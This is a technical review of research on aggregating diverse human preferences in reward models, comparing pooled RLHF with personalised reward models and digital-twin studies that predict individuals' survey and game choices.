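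Shirali and colleagues need much more information to recover the average reward exactly. They ask one person of every type about each pair of answers and keep only the cases where everyone agrees. In a panel of ten patients, for example, seven might mildly prefer A (a reward gap of 1) and three strongly prefer B (a gap of 4). When all ten agree, the odds that they agree on B are e^(3×4 − 7×1) = e^5 to 1. The logarithm of those odds, divided by ten, is 0.5, which is exactly B's lead in average reward. But this panel would agree only about once in 10,000 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every case of disagreement.

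The method was tested by training an 8-billion-parameter language model on real chatbot conversations, with labels from three types of simulated rater who preferred answers of different lengths. The resulting reward model agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. The experiment did not capture the method's main drawback, because the simulated raters answered again until they agreed.

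Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the data, but it takes more training and storage and works only if developers can learn each type's rewards. A developer who wants one good reward function for everyone may therefore have to build several first.

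### Majorities that go round in circles

Some populations have majority preferences that no reward function can represent, even though every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of patients want frankness and rank three answers in the order percentage, hint, silence. Another third want gentleness and rank them hint, silence, percentage. The rest dislike vagueness and rank them silence, percentage, hint. Two thirds of the patients then prefer the percentage to the hint, two thirds prefer the hint to silence, and two thirds prefer silence to the percentage, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

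*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if majority preferences contain no ties and no cycles, some reward function ranks the answers as the majority does. But RLHF will not necessarily find that function. In the colour example, there is no cycle and the majority prefers blue to red, but the pooled reward still ranks red above blue.

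With three answers there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. As the number of answers n grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. For any group of at least three labellers, its probability is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (Dong and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of answers that grows.)

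The proof assumes that each labeller's ranking is a random draw. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which better answers tend to come earlier but no answer is more attractive than another by more than a fixed factor. Under the Luce model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another. A single reward function therefore represents the population as a whole perfectly, and the cycles appear only because a small panel of labellers is an imperfect sample of it. The theorem also counts cycles among bad answers that no assistant would give.

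Preferences with more structure may produce no cycles. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The patients who prefer silence to a hint break that condition. Liu and colleagues mention that researchers have found cycles in real data, but their theorem does not establish how common cycles are in people's preferences between chatbot answers.

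*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how cycles worsen a reward model's predictions. The model bases its reward for each answer on a representation, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text, so two answers with the same representation must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart compare the model's predictions with the best possible predictions of the pooled choices, and prove that the shortfall has exactly two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as if they were the same. The agreement cost comes from choices that no reward function could fit, even among answers with different representations.

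Suppose the representation records only whether an answer contains a number. The model can't distinguish the hint from silence, so it predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of patients prefer the hint. This error is embedding loss. A richer representation that separates all three answers removes the embedding loss, but the preferences still form a cycle, and the model still predicts an even split on every pair. The size of the shortfall doesn't change, but all of it is now agreement cost.

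Dong and colleagues allow raters to differ in any way, as long as each follows the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that a richer representation keeps every distinction a poorer one makes, and that the predicted probabilities stay within certain limits. Under these assumptions, the embedding loss can only fall as the representation gets richer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that the best representation may be of intermediate size. In tests on simulated data and real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total shortfall was often smallest at such a size.

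That conclusion does not hold for a model that fits as well as it can. Such a model could give the same scores as before without using the extra detail in a richer representation, so its total shortfall would never increase. Any increase must come from imperfect fitting or from the limits on the predictions. More importantly, a richer description of the answers cannot remove the agreement cost, but a description of the patient could, because there is no cycle within any of the three groups.

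### Moral disagreement between groups

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single policy can always act in ways that every cultural group finds morally acceptable. In the paper's model, each group judges every action in every context as either acceptable or unacceptable. The argument assumes that each group's judgments are consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the assistant cannot avoid the problem by refusing to act.

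These assumptions are not quite strong enough to support the conclusion. Suppose one group would accept a percentage or a hint, and another would accept a hint or silence. They disagree about the percentage, but a hint satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if, in some context, every action is unacceptable to somebody. That condition is plausible for some moral questions, but it is almost the same as the conclusion.

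Habib and colleagues also argue that combining the groups' views can produce a policy that satisfies none of them. Suppose each of three groups gives a different action an approval of 1 and every other action 0.2, and is satisfied only if its average approval is at least 0.5. If the assistant picks each group's favourite a third of the time, every group's average is 0.47, so none is satisfied. But the assistant could instead always pick one group's favourite, which would give the same total approval and fully satisfy that group.

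Their argument is also about what an assistant does rather than what a model can predict, since one model could correctly predict that one group would object to an action and another would approve. Giving each group the answer it prefers would help in some cases, but not when people object to what the assistant tells others. For example, someone who thinks that no dying patient should hear a percentage would still object if the assistant gave one to other patients.

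### The case for a common default

Pooling works well when people agree. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and a shared reward function can learn this without asking each person. If everyone prefers A to B, Borda count always ranks A above B. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better than personalisation when truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In their experiment, the simulated raters disagreed about length, but the pooled reward still matched the average in nine cases out of ten.

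Gölz and colleagues measure how bad pooling can be by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained assistant delivers. In the 70/30 example, if each patient's less preferred answer counts as 0, the average is 0.7 when everyone gets A and 1.2 when everyone gets B, so choosing A has a distortion of 1.7. When preferences can be as strong as 4 units, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1. RLHF can do much worse, because with the usual penalty for departing from the original language model, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with the strength of people's preferences.

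*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues) traces this exponential growth to a different cause. The growth occurs when the answers people compared are very different from those the original model tends to give. If the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper therefore concludes that differences between users are not usually enough to make RLHF break down. This is good evidence that developers can control the worst failures of pooling by choosing which answers to compare. That choice does not remove the smaller loss in the 70/30 example, which comes from the disagreement itself.

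A policy can also do well on average but serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to compare a single policy for everyone with one that could use group membership. The single policy came from a training method with the best possible worst-case guarantee for the whole population. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under the single policy and 1.08 under the other, which means it got 78% of what its own best fixed choice would have provided, instead of 93%. Most people would accept that shortfall in coffee, but a patient who is hurt by a percentage she did not want to hear has more to lose, even if the default suits most other patients.

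### Which universal models this rules out

These results show that a shared reward function fails as a model of individual preferences. In the 70/30 population, it predicts a 52% chance of choosing A for every patient, when the true chance is 73% in the larger group and 2% in the smaller one. If it has to predict a single choice, it always predicts A and is right 52% of the time, whereas a model that used each patient's group would be right 81% of the time. The shared reward function is also an unreliable summary of the population, because it can differ from both the average and the majority. It may still be a reasonable default when people mostly agree or the stakes are low.

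None of the results rules out a model conditioned on information about each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem concerns information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, so adding that information avoids the problem. But the model will still pool people whose inputs are identical. If its only information about the Dutch cancer patients were their sex, for example, it would pool the women who wanted the figure with those who did not.

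Fitting a separate model to each person avoids pooling different people's choices, but a model that does not include the situation as an input would still pool a nurse's choices at home with her choices on the ward.

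## One model that takes the person as an input

A person-conditioned model usually has only a few comparisons from each person. People in PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, had fewer than six conversations each on average. The model therefore has to learn from other people how preferences vary, then use a new person's few comparisons to infer that person's preferences. Existing designs represent the new person as a short list of weights, a code computed by a neural network, or a description in words.

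### Shared features and personal weights

Three groups proposed almost the same design in 2025: Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*; Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, who call their method PReF. Person h's reward for answer y to question x is

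r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The features φ are scores that one neural network gives to every answer, and they are the same for everybody, while each person h has their own weights w. Recommender systems have long used this idea to fill in a table with a row for each person and a column for each film, by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain the whole table. An assistant has too many possible answers to give each one a column, so the network computes an answer's features from its text.

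To train the model, developers need ordinary comparisons, each labeled with an anonymous rater ID. The program adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together until the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. Nobody has to name the features, and raters don't have to explain their choices. For a new person, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

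LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so it can represent a person who dislikes what one feature rewards only if another feature rewards the opposite. The other two versions allow negative weights.

### What three comparisons can show

Suppose the model has learned two features of answers to the cancer patient's question, frankness and warmth, and a new patient gives them weights a and b. If she never chooses by mistake, only the direction of the pair (a, b) affects her choices, so we can picture that direction as an arrow on a 360-degree dial.

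| Comparison | Her choice | What follows | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank or vague, equally warm | Frank | a > 0 | 180° |
| Warm or cool, equally frank | Warm | b > 0 | 90° |
| One unit franker or one unit warmer | Warmer | b > a | 45° |

The model can now predict choices she has never made. Between an answer that is one unit franker and one that is two units warmer, she will take the warmer one, because 2b is greater than a. The model can't yet predict whether she would give up one unit of warmth for three units of frankness, because b could be more or less than 3a, so that would be a good fourth question. Asking her to choose between a frank, warm answer and a vague, cool one would add no information, because every remaining direction gives the same prediction.

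PReF applies this principle by asking about the pair of answers whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights that are still plausible. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

Noise makes the three answers much less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a patient with weights a = 1 and b = 2 would give all three answers with probability 0.47. A patient who dislikes frankness, with a = −1 and b = 2, would give them with probability 0.23. The evidence therefore favours the first patient by only about two to one. The answers also put no upper limit on her weights, since doubling both a and b makes all three choices more probable. PReF therefore penalises large weights.

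### Codes and written descriptions

Poddar and co-authors proposed variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. As Bose and colleagues describe it, one network converts all of a person's comparisons into a code, which is a list of numbers. A second network takes the code and an answer and returns a reward. The reward need not be a weighted sum of features, so VPL can represent more complicated differences between people. VPL also doesn't have to fit anything for a new person, because the first network computes their code in one step.

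*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines the two designs in a method called VRF. Its network represents a person as a probability distribution that narrows as she makes more comparisons. VRF then sets her weights by measuring how close this distribution is to each of several typical preference patterns learned from everyone. Computing a newcomer's weights takes less than a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that fit the weights.

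Text-based methods use a language model's existing knowledge of people. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, SynthesizeMe, in which a language model guesses why a person made certain choices and writes a short persona. The persona and a few informative past choices then go into the prompt of the model that judges new answers. SynthesizeMe uses the same persona for every question.

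P-GenRM instead writes a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for each question, then scores the answers against the list. When one user asked for music, it gave 30 points to helpful, specific suggestions. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it added a 15-point criterion for philosophical engagement. A person can read such a list and object to it, which is hard to do with weights for unnamed features. P-GenRM can also repeat this process several times, include lists written for similar users, and average the scores.

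### Why more raters matter more than more answers

Barreto and colleagues analyse how many people developers need to consult. They suppose that m raters, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. A model's loss on a comparison is a measure of its error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a given model's average loss on these comparisons and its average loss in the whole population is at most

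(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))]

where g = ln(2/δ). V₁ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and V₂ is the variance of the average loss between people.

More answers per rater reduce the effect of V₁ but not of V₂. A hundred raters might happen to be easier to predict than everyone else, and asking them more questions would never reveal it. Suppose V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 5%.

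| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The upper limit on the gap is lower with a thousand raters who each answer once than with a hundred raters who each give unlimited answers. For any fixed number of answers, the limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. The actual gap may be smaller than this limit.

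If each rater gave only one answer, though, each label would appear only once and carry no information, leaving the developer with anonymous comparisons. To apply their result to new people, Barreto and colleagues assume that the program also gets a separate set of comparisons from each person to fit the weights. A developer should therefore ask each rater enough questions to fit the weights, and spend the rest of the budget on new raters.

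### What the features leave out

A model can have a small gap and still have a large error, because it can do equally badly on its raters and on everyone else. Its lowest possible error depends on whether the features cover what people differ on. The restriction to these features is the design's inductive bias, and a newcomer's answers cannot correct it, because they change only her weights on them.

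If frankness is the model's only feature, no weight can produce the ranking of the patient who prefers both the percentage and silence to a hint. The model can only rank answers from most to least frank or the reverse. Adding a feature for how far an answer is from the middle of the frankness scale would solve the problem, but the model will learn that feature only if enough raters share her dislike of hints.

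Barreto and colleagues tested whether the features of an ordinary pooled reward model are enough to predict individual preferences. They simulated users who each like or dislike 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and fitted personal weights for 500 new users from ten comparisons each. Predictions based on the pooled model's features were no better than those of the pooled model itself, while predictions based on features learned from data that identified each rater were right about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same number of examples in their prompts.

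It is unclear how many features are needed to describe a person's preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six on a version of PRISM. But a language model had supplied many of the preferences in that version, because the original has too few cases of different people judging the same answers. The result may therefore reflect how a language model simulates differences between people.

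### Simulated users and real people

Most of the impressive results come from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues simulate users whose rewards are exactly a weighted sum of features, as their model assumes. The users in PersonalLLM, a popular test set, are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, so they fit the assumption too. Success on such data shows that a program can find the weights when users fit the assumption, but not that real people fit it.

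The table compares pooled models with the best personalised model in each test. The first three rows come from the VRF experiments, and the last two come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of P-GenRM. Those tests used larger models and questions chosen because personal preferences matter in answering them.

| Data | Whose preferences | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
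| Summaries of Reddit posts | Real raters | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | Real participants | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, selected | 131 real users | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| PRISM, selected | 720 real participants | 63.3% | 65.3% |

Personalisation removes about half of the pooled model's errors for the simulated users, but about one in 25 for the full set of PRISM participants. LoRe and VPL did no better than the pooled model on PRISM, scoring 60.0% and 59.2%. The difference between simulated and real users may be partly because real people answer less consistently, which would limit any model.

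Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers so that the program could fit their weights, and then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to them. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features came from simulated users, so this is some evidence that features can transfer from simulations to people. But nobody compared the adapted answers with answers adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

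### How much a few answers help

P-GenRM's accuracy rises sharply with the first few comparisons. On the Chatbot Arena data, Zhang and colleagues report 60% with one past comparison per user, 65% with two, and 73% with either three or four. The pooled model scored 67% without any comparisons, so on these figures P-GenRM is worth using only once a user has made three. Averaging 16 of its own attempts with eight based on similar users raised its accuracy to 76%. Using only the eight similar users gave 67%, no better than the pooled model, and on PRISM it gave 58%, clearly worse than the pooled model. Other people's preferences improved P-GenRM's predictions but could not replace the person's own.

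Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on newcomers with three past interactions, using LaMP-QA, a set of questions that people had asked online. This test is much weaker evidence. P-GenRM had to rank six language models by the quality of their answers, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with a ranking produced by three other language models. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, scored 0.62. With only six items to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.057. P-GenRM and Qwen3-235B differed by one such swap in each of the three subject areas, and Qwen3-235B did better in at least one. Ranking six models overall also requires less knowledge of individuals than choosing between two answers for one person.

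### The 76% ceiling

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 2,830 of the LaMP-QA questions, each from a different person. Each person had explained what they needed, and a language model had turned the explanation into a list of requirements. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both types of answer highly for accuracy and relevance, though the second type scored slightly lower. A reward model passes if it ranks the first answer higher.

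No model in the main test scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72% on art and entertainment and 76% on the other two. Larger models were not reliably better. Skywork models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters both averaged 67%, and one with 8 billion averaged 69%. InternLM2 averaged 71% with 7 billion parameters but 66% with 20 billion. Developers have released stronger models since.

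These scores are a poor measure of personalisation because the models in the main test had no information about the person. They show how well a model can do with general good sense alone. For example, most people with a problem at work would benefit from advice on talking to their supervisor, so a model can guess that requirement without knowing who is asking.

Adding the person's past questions to the prompt made general reward models worse, probably because their training had not included such questions. Models trained to use them had mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, past questions helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, a plain Bradley–Terry model that did not use them performed best.

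When Gemini-3-Flash received the actual list of requirements, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. This result is partly circular because the answers had been written to meet those requirements or avoid meeting them. Still, it suggests that the hard part is inferring a person's needs from their history, rather than applying a known list. The people who asked the questions never judged the answers, so the test measures agreement with their stated needs, not with their choices.

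### Swapping one person's weights for another's

A personalized model can beat a pooled one without having learned much about individuals, for instance because its training data is better. One way to check is to give each user someone else's weights. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) used this check in a comparison of VPL, PReF, LoRe, SynthesizeMe and several other methods. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit a particular reviewer on Amazon, Yelp or Google. A language model wrote 64 explanations, and each method picked the one it expected to be closest to the reviewer's own.

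The measure was ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts from 0 to 1. On the Amazon data, VPL scored 0.263, PReF 0.260 and LoRe 0.250. SynthesizeMe scored 0.196, close to choosing at random. A small network trained without comparisons from the reviewers scored 0.264. Swapping users' weights or examples changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method.

The methods had therefore learned to pick good explanations, but hardly used what they had learned about each reviewer. Ma, Zhang and Zhao argue that this is because the language model had already seen the reviewer's profile, so all 64 candidates suited that reviewer and little was left to personalise. This is plausible, so the result may not apply when the candidates are more varied. Overlap in wording is also a crude proxy for preference, and no human judged the explanations. But the swap is easy to run,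 and using it in the other studies in this section would make their results much easier to interpret.

### New people, new topics and new situations

A method can predict newcomers' choices poorly even when they come from the same population as the raters. In the VRF experiments on the most varied simulated users, PReF predicted 94% of the choices of users in its training data but only 81% of newcomers' choices. The pooled model, which does not personalise, predicted 91% of newcomers' choices, so PReF's personalisation made its predictions for them worse. VRF's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so not every model with shared features has this problem.

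A model's average accuracy can also hide groups for which its predictions are poor. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM participants into 50 groups with similar preferences, and P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst group to 75% in the best. The groups were based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of people, so anyone it described inaccurately could be in the wrong group.

Few tests change the topic while keeping the people the same. Ma, Gao and colleagues trained their personalised models on Chatbot Arena conversations and tested them on LaMP-QA questions, so both the topics and the people changed. One method, PAL, represents each person as an ideal point and ranks answers higher the closer they are to it. It averaged 50%, which is chance, without the person's past questions and 55% with them. Ma, Gao and colleagues had to modify PAL to work with only one question per person, so the original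 might do better.

A person whose preferences depend on the situation is harder to represent. The model gives the nurse who wants percentages on the ward but not at home the same weights in both places. It could still represent her preferences if it had one feature for percentages in professional questions and another for percentages in personal ones. But then it could not learn her weight for the professional feature from her choices at home, unless other people's choices showed that the two weights tend to be correlated. If she typed the same words in both places, the features would be identical, and no set of weights could capture the difference in what she wants.

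Writing a new persona for each question seems to help with this problem. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues' version scored 69% on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM, while SynthesizeMe's fixed persona scored 68% and 58%. The VRF paper leaves context-dependent and changing preferences to future work.

### Whether this is still one model

Barreto and colleagues' model has about two billion shared parameters, and the version they used in most comparisons adds 32 weights per person. Storing 32 weights for each of eight billion people would take about a terabyte, which fits on one hard disk. This is one way to build the billions of preference models that Russell proposed, and those models would share nearly all their parameters.

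How much of the model people share depends on the number of features. With one feature, people can only agree with a single ranking, reverse it or be indifferent. With very many features, as Barreto and colleagues note, the model can become a separate model for each rater. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each person to match PReF.

The claim that one model can serve everyone thus means that people differ in a limited number of ways, which a developer can learn from some people and apply to others. Private weights are consistent with this claim because they have no meaning without the shared features. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many combinations of features and weights give exactly the same rewards. For example, doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight for it leaves every reward unchanged. Someone who obtained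 only a patient's 32 weights could not tell whether she liked frankness.

All three versions also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they can give the dieter a high weight for cake even if he wants help to stop eating it.

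## How accurately one model predicts a particular person

Personalised reward models usually have data on only a few of a person's choices, and in tests on real people they have beaten pooled models by only two to six percentage points. A digital twin, a language model that imitates a particular person, can use much more data, such as a life interview and answers to hundreds of survey questions. One language model can imitate anyone who supplies the data, so digital twins test how well a person-conditioned model works when it has plenty of information. The tests compare a twin's answers with the person's, so even a perfect score would not show what the person wants.

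### A two-hour interview and a survey

Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their childhood, family, work and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

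For the study's November 2026 revision, the researchers gave parts of this material to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer as each participant would. They hid the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated an interview question.

| What the model knew | GSS answers matched | Personality correlation | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
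| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey, after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The first row shows a baseline without a language model, which predicts the sample's most common answer for everyone, or the sample's average choice in the games. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

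On the GSS, predictions from demographics were only one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer, while predictions from the interview and survey together were 13.5 points more accurate. Retest agreement, which is how often people gave the same answer two weeks later, was 20.2 points above that baseline. The model therefore closed about two thirds of the gap, and fine-tuning raised the share to about four fifths. The same fine-tuning with only demographics as input gave an accuracy of 62.2%, so the improvement depended on information about individuals.

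Some of this accuracy comes from looking up facts. Opus 5.5 judged that a typical interview stated the answers to about a tenth of the GSS questions, and stated or implied about four tenths. One participant said "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which settles whether this person has a supervisor at work. Opinions are closer to preferences and harder to look up, since the interviews stated or implied only about a quarter of them. Still, the interview and survey raised accuracy on political questions from 62% with demographics alone to 71%, and on social and moral questions from 61% to 69%. Retest agreement on these questions was 78% and 79%, respectively.

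The extra information also moved the model away from its default answers. With only demographics, its answers matched those of a version given no personal information 75% of the time, and the actual person's 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, the first figure fell to 64% and the second rose to 73%. But the predictions still tied attitudes too closely to political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 in the participants' own answers. The model is therefore probably worse at predicting people whose opinions don't fit their politics.

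### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A model could score above the 79.5% retest figure, because a retest compares two unreliable answers, whereas a prediction compares one unreliable answer with a guess that can stay the same. Suppose someone answers yes to a question on 88.5% of occasions and no on the rest. Two of their answers will match about 80% of the time (0.885² + 0.115²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 88.5% of the time.

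We can work out limits for any number of possible answers. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that a person gives each answer, and let p be the largest of them. If the two occasions are independent, retest agreement is A = p₁² + p₂² + …. The best possible model always predicts the likeliest answer, so its accuracy is p. Then

A ≤ p ≤ √A

The first inequality holds because replacing one factor of each square with p cannot reduce the sum, and the new sum equals p because the probabilities add up to 1. The second holds because p² is one of the terms in A. The same limits apply to averages over many people and questions, so an agreement of 79.5% puts the best possible accuracy between 79.5% and 89.2%.

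Where the limit falls in that range depends on whether people are inconsistent about a few questions or about all of them. If every question had two answers, and people had fixed answers to 59% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, they would agree with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and no model could be more accurate than that. If everyone were slightly unreliable about every question, the limit would be near the top of the range. With a limit of 89.2%, the interview and survey would have closed only 45% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and the limit, and fine-tuning would have raised that to 53%.

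The calculation assumes that people do not remember their first answers. If some participants repeated answers from memory, the true limit could be below 79.5%. Park and colleagues suspect this happened to some extent, because their participants were more consistent than earlier research on the GSS would suggest. The average retest correlation on 131 questions was 0.81, while an earlier analysis of interviews two years apart estimated the reliability of the same questions at 0.73.

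On a few questions, a model has predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants repeated them on a retest. In the study's original analysis, GPT-4o predicted with 97% accuracy whether a participant's mother had worked while the participant was growing up. That was about 1.05 times the rate at which participants gave the same answer on the retest.

Correlations have a similar limit. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that, in classical test theory, the correlation between a noisy score and the true value behind it is the square root of the score's reliability. For GSS questions with ordered answers, the retest correlation was 0.76, so a model that predicted everyone's true position perfectly would reach about 0.87. Given the interview and survey, Opus 5.5 reached 0.64. After correcting for noise on both sides, Park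 and colleagues estimated its correlation with people's true positions at 0.74, so it captured a little over half of the stable variation between people.

### Choices with money at stake

The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the five economic games. In one of these, the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. With the interview and survey, the model's average error across the five games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting the average choice for everyone.

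The model was also poor at predicting which participants would be more generous than others. Within each game, the correlation between its predictions and people's choices averaged 0.11, compared with a retest correlation of 0.44. No participant said in their interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds to infer it in only 5.5% of cases.

Fine-tuning on hundreds of other people's choices in the same games reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. This suggests that the interviews and surveys contain little information about how people play, though the training method may also be at fault. Either way, it is a serious limitation for a preference model, because people's choices affected what they earned in the games but not in the survey.

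### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Columbia University, found much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which tested digital twins on questions further from their data. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media, and compared each twin's answers with that person's.

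They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.833.

| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the individual | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
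| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding people's earlier answers to their demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 0.748 is also less impressive than it sounds, because cautious guesses score well on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly along a continuous scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75.

Twins from the same panel had appeared to do well in an earlier test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they predicted hidden answers to more familiar tasks with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the human retest figure. But Peng and colleagues point out that nobody had compared those twins with ones given only demographics, so the test could not show how much the other personal data had helped.

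In the new studies, the personal data improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins given all the data might predict 3 and 5, which orders the two people correctly but is still one point off for each. A market researcher looking for likely customers could use that ordering. An assistant serving one person has to predict which option that person prefers, and a comparison with other people may not help.

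### Why the results differ so much

In Park and colleagues' study, personal data made survey predictions 12.4 percentage points more accurate than demographics did, but in the Columbia studies it added almost nothing. The choice of model probably explains little of this difference. Most of the Columbia results come from GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model much weaker than Opus 5.5, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better. In Park and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o whatever information it had, so personal data added nearly as much with GPT-4o (12.1 points) as with Opus 5.5 (12.4).

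The studies also report different kinds of correlation. For personality, Park and colleagues correlate a model's five predicted scores with one person's five actual scores, then average the result over people. A model can do well on this measure by predicting high scores on the traits where most people score highly. The Columbia figure of 0.197 is a correlation across different people's answers to the same question, so a model must predict how people differ to do well on it.

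The kind of correlation makes a large difference in the games. A model given only demographics had a correlation of 0.56 with each person's choices across the five games, because most people give more in some games than in others. Its correlation across people within each game was 0.04. For personality, the model given the interview had a correlation of 0.83 across traits and 0.56 across people. Using the same kind of correlation therefore removes only part of the contrast, since 0.56 is still much higher than 0.197.

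Noise in the Columbia participants' answers cannot explain the rest. For 0.197 to be the highest possible correlation, the reliability of those answers would have to be about 0.04, which would make them almost random. Even the choices in Park and colleagues' games had a retest correlation of 0.44, which would allow predictions to correlate with them at up to about 0.66.

The kind of question probably explains most of the remaining difference. Park and colleagues withheld some of a person's survey answers and gave the model the person's other answers to the same survey, along with an interview that covered many of the same subjects. The Columbia twins predicted reactions to situations that their data barely covered. Park and colleagues' model also had little relevant data for the games, and its correlation across people there was 0.11, even lower than the Columbia average.

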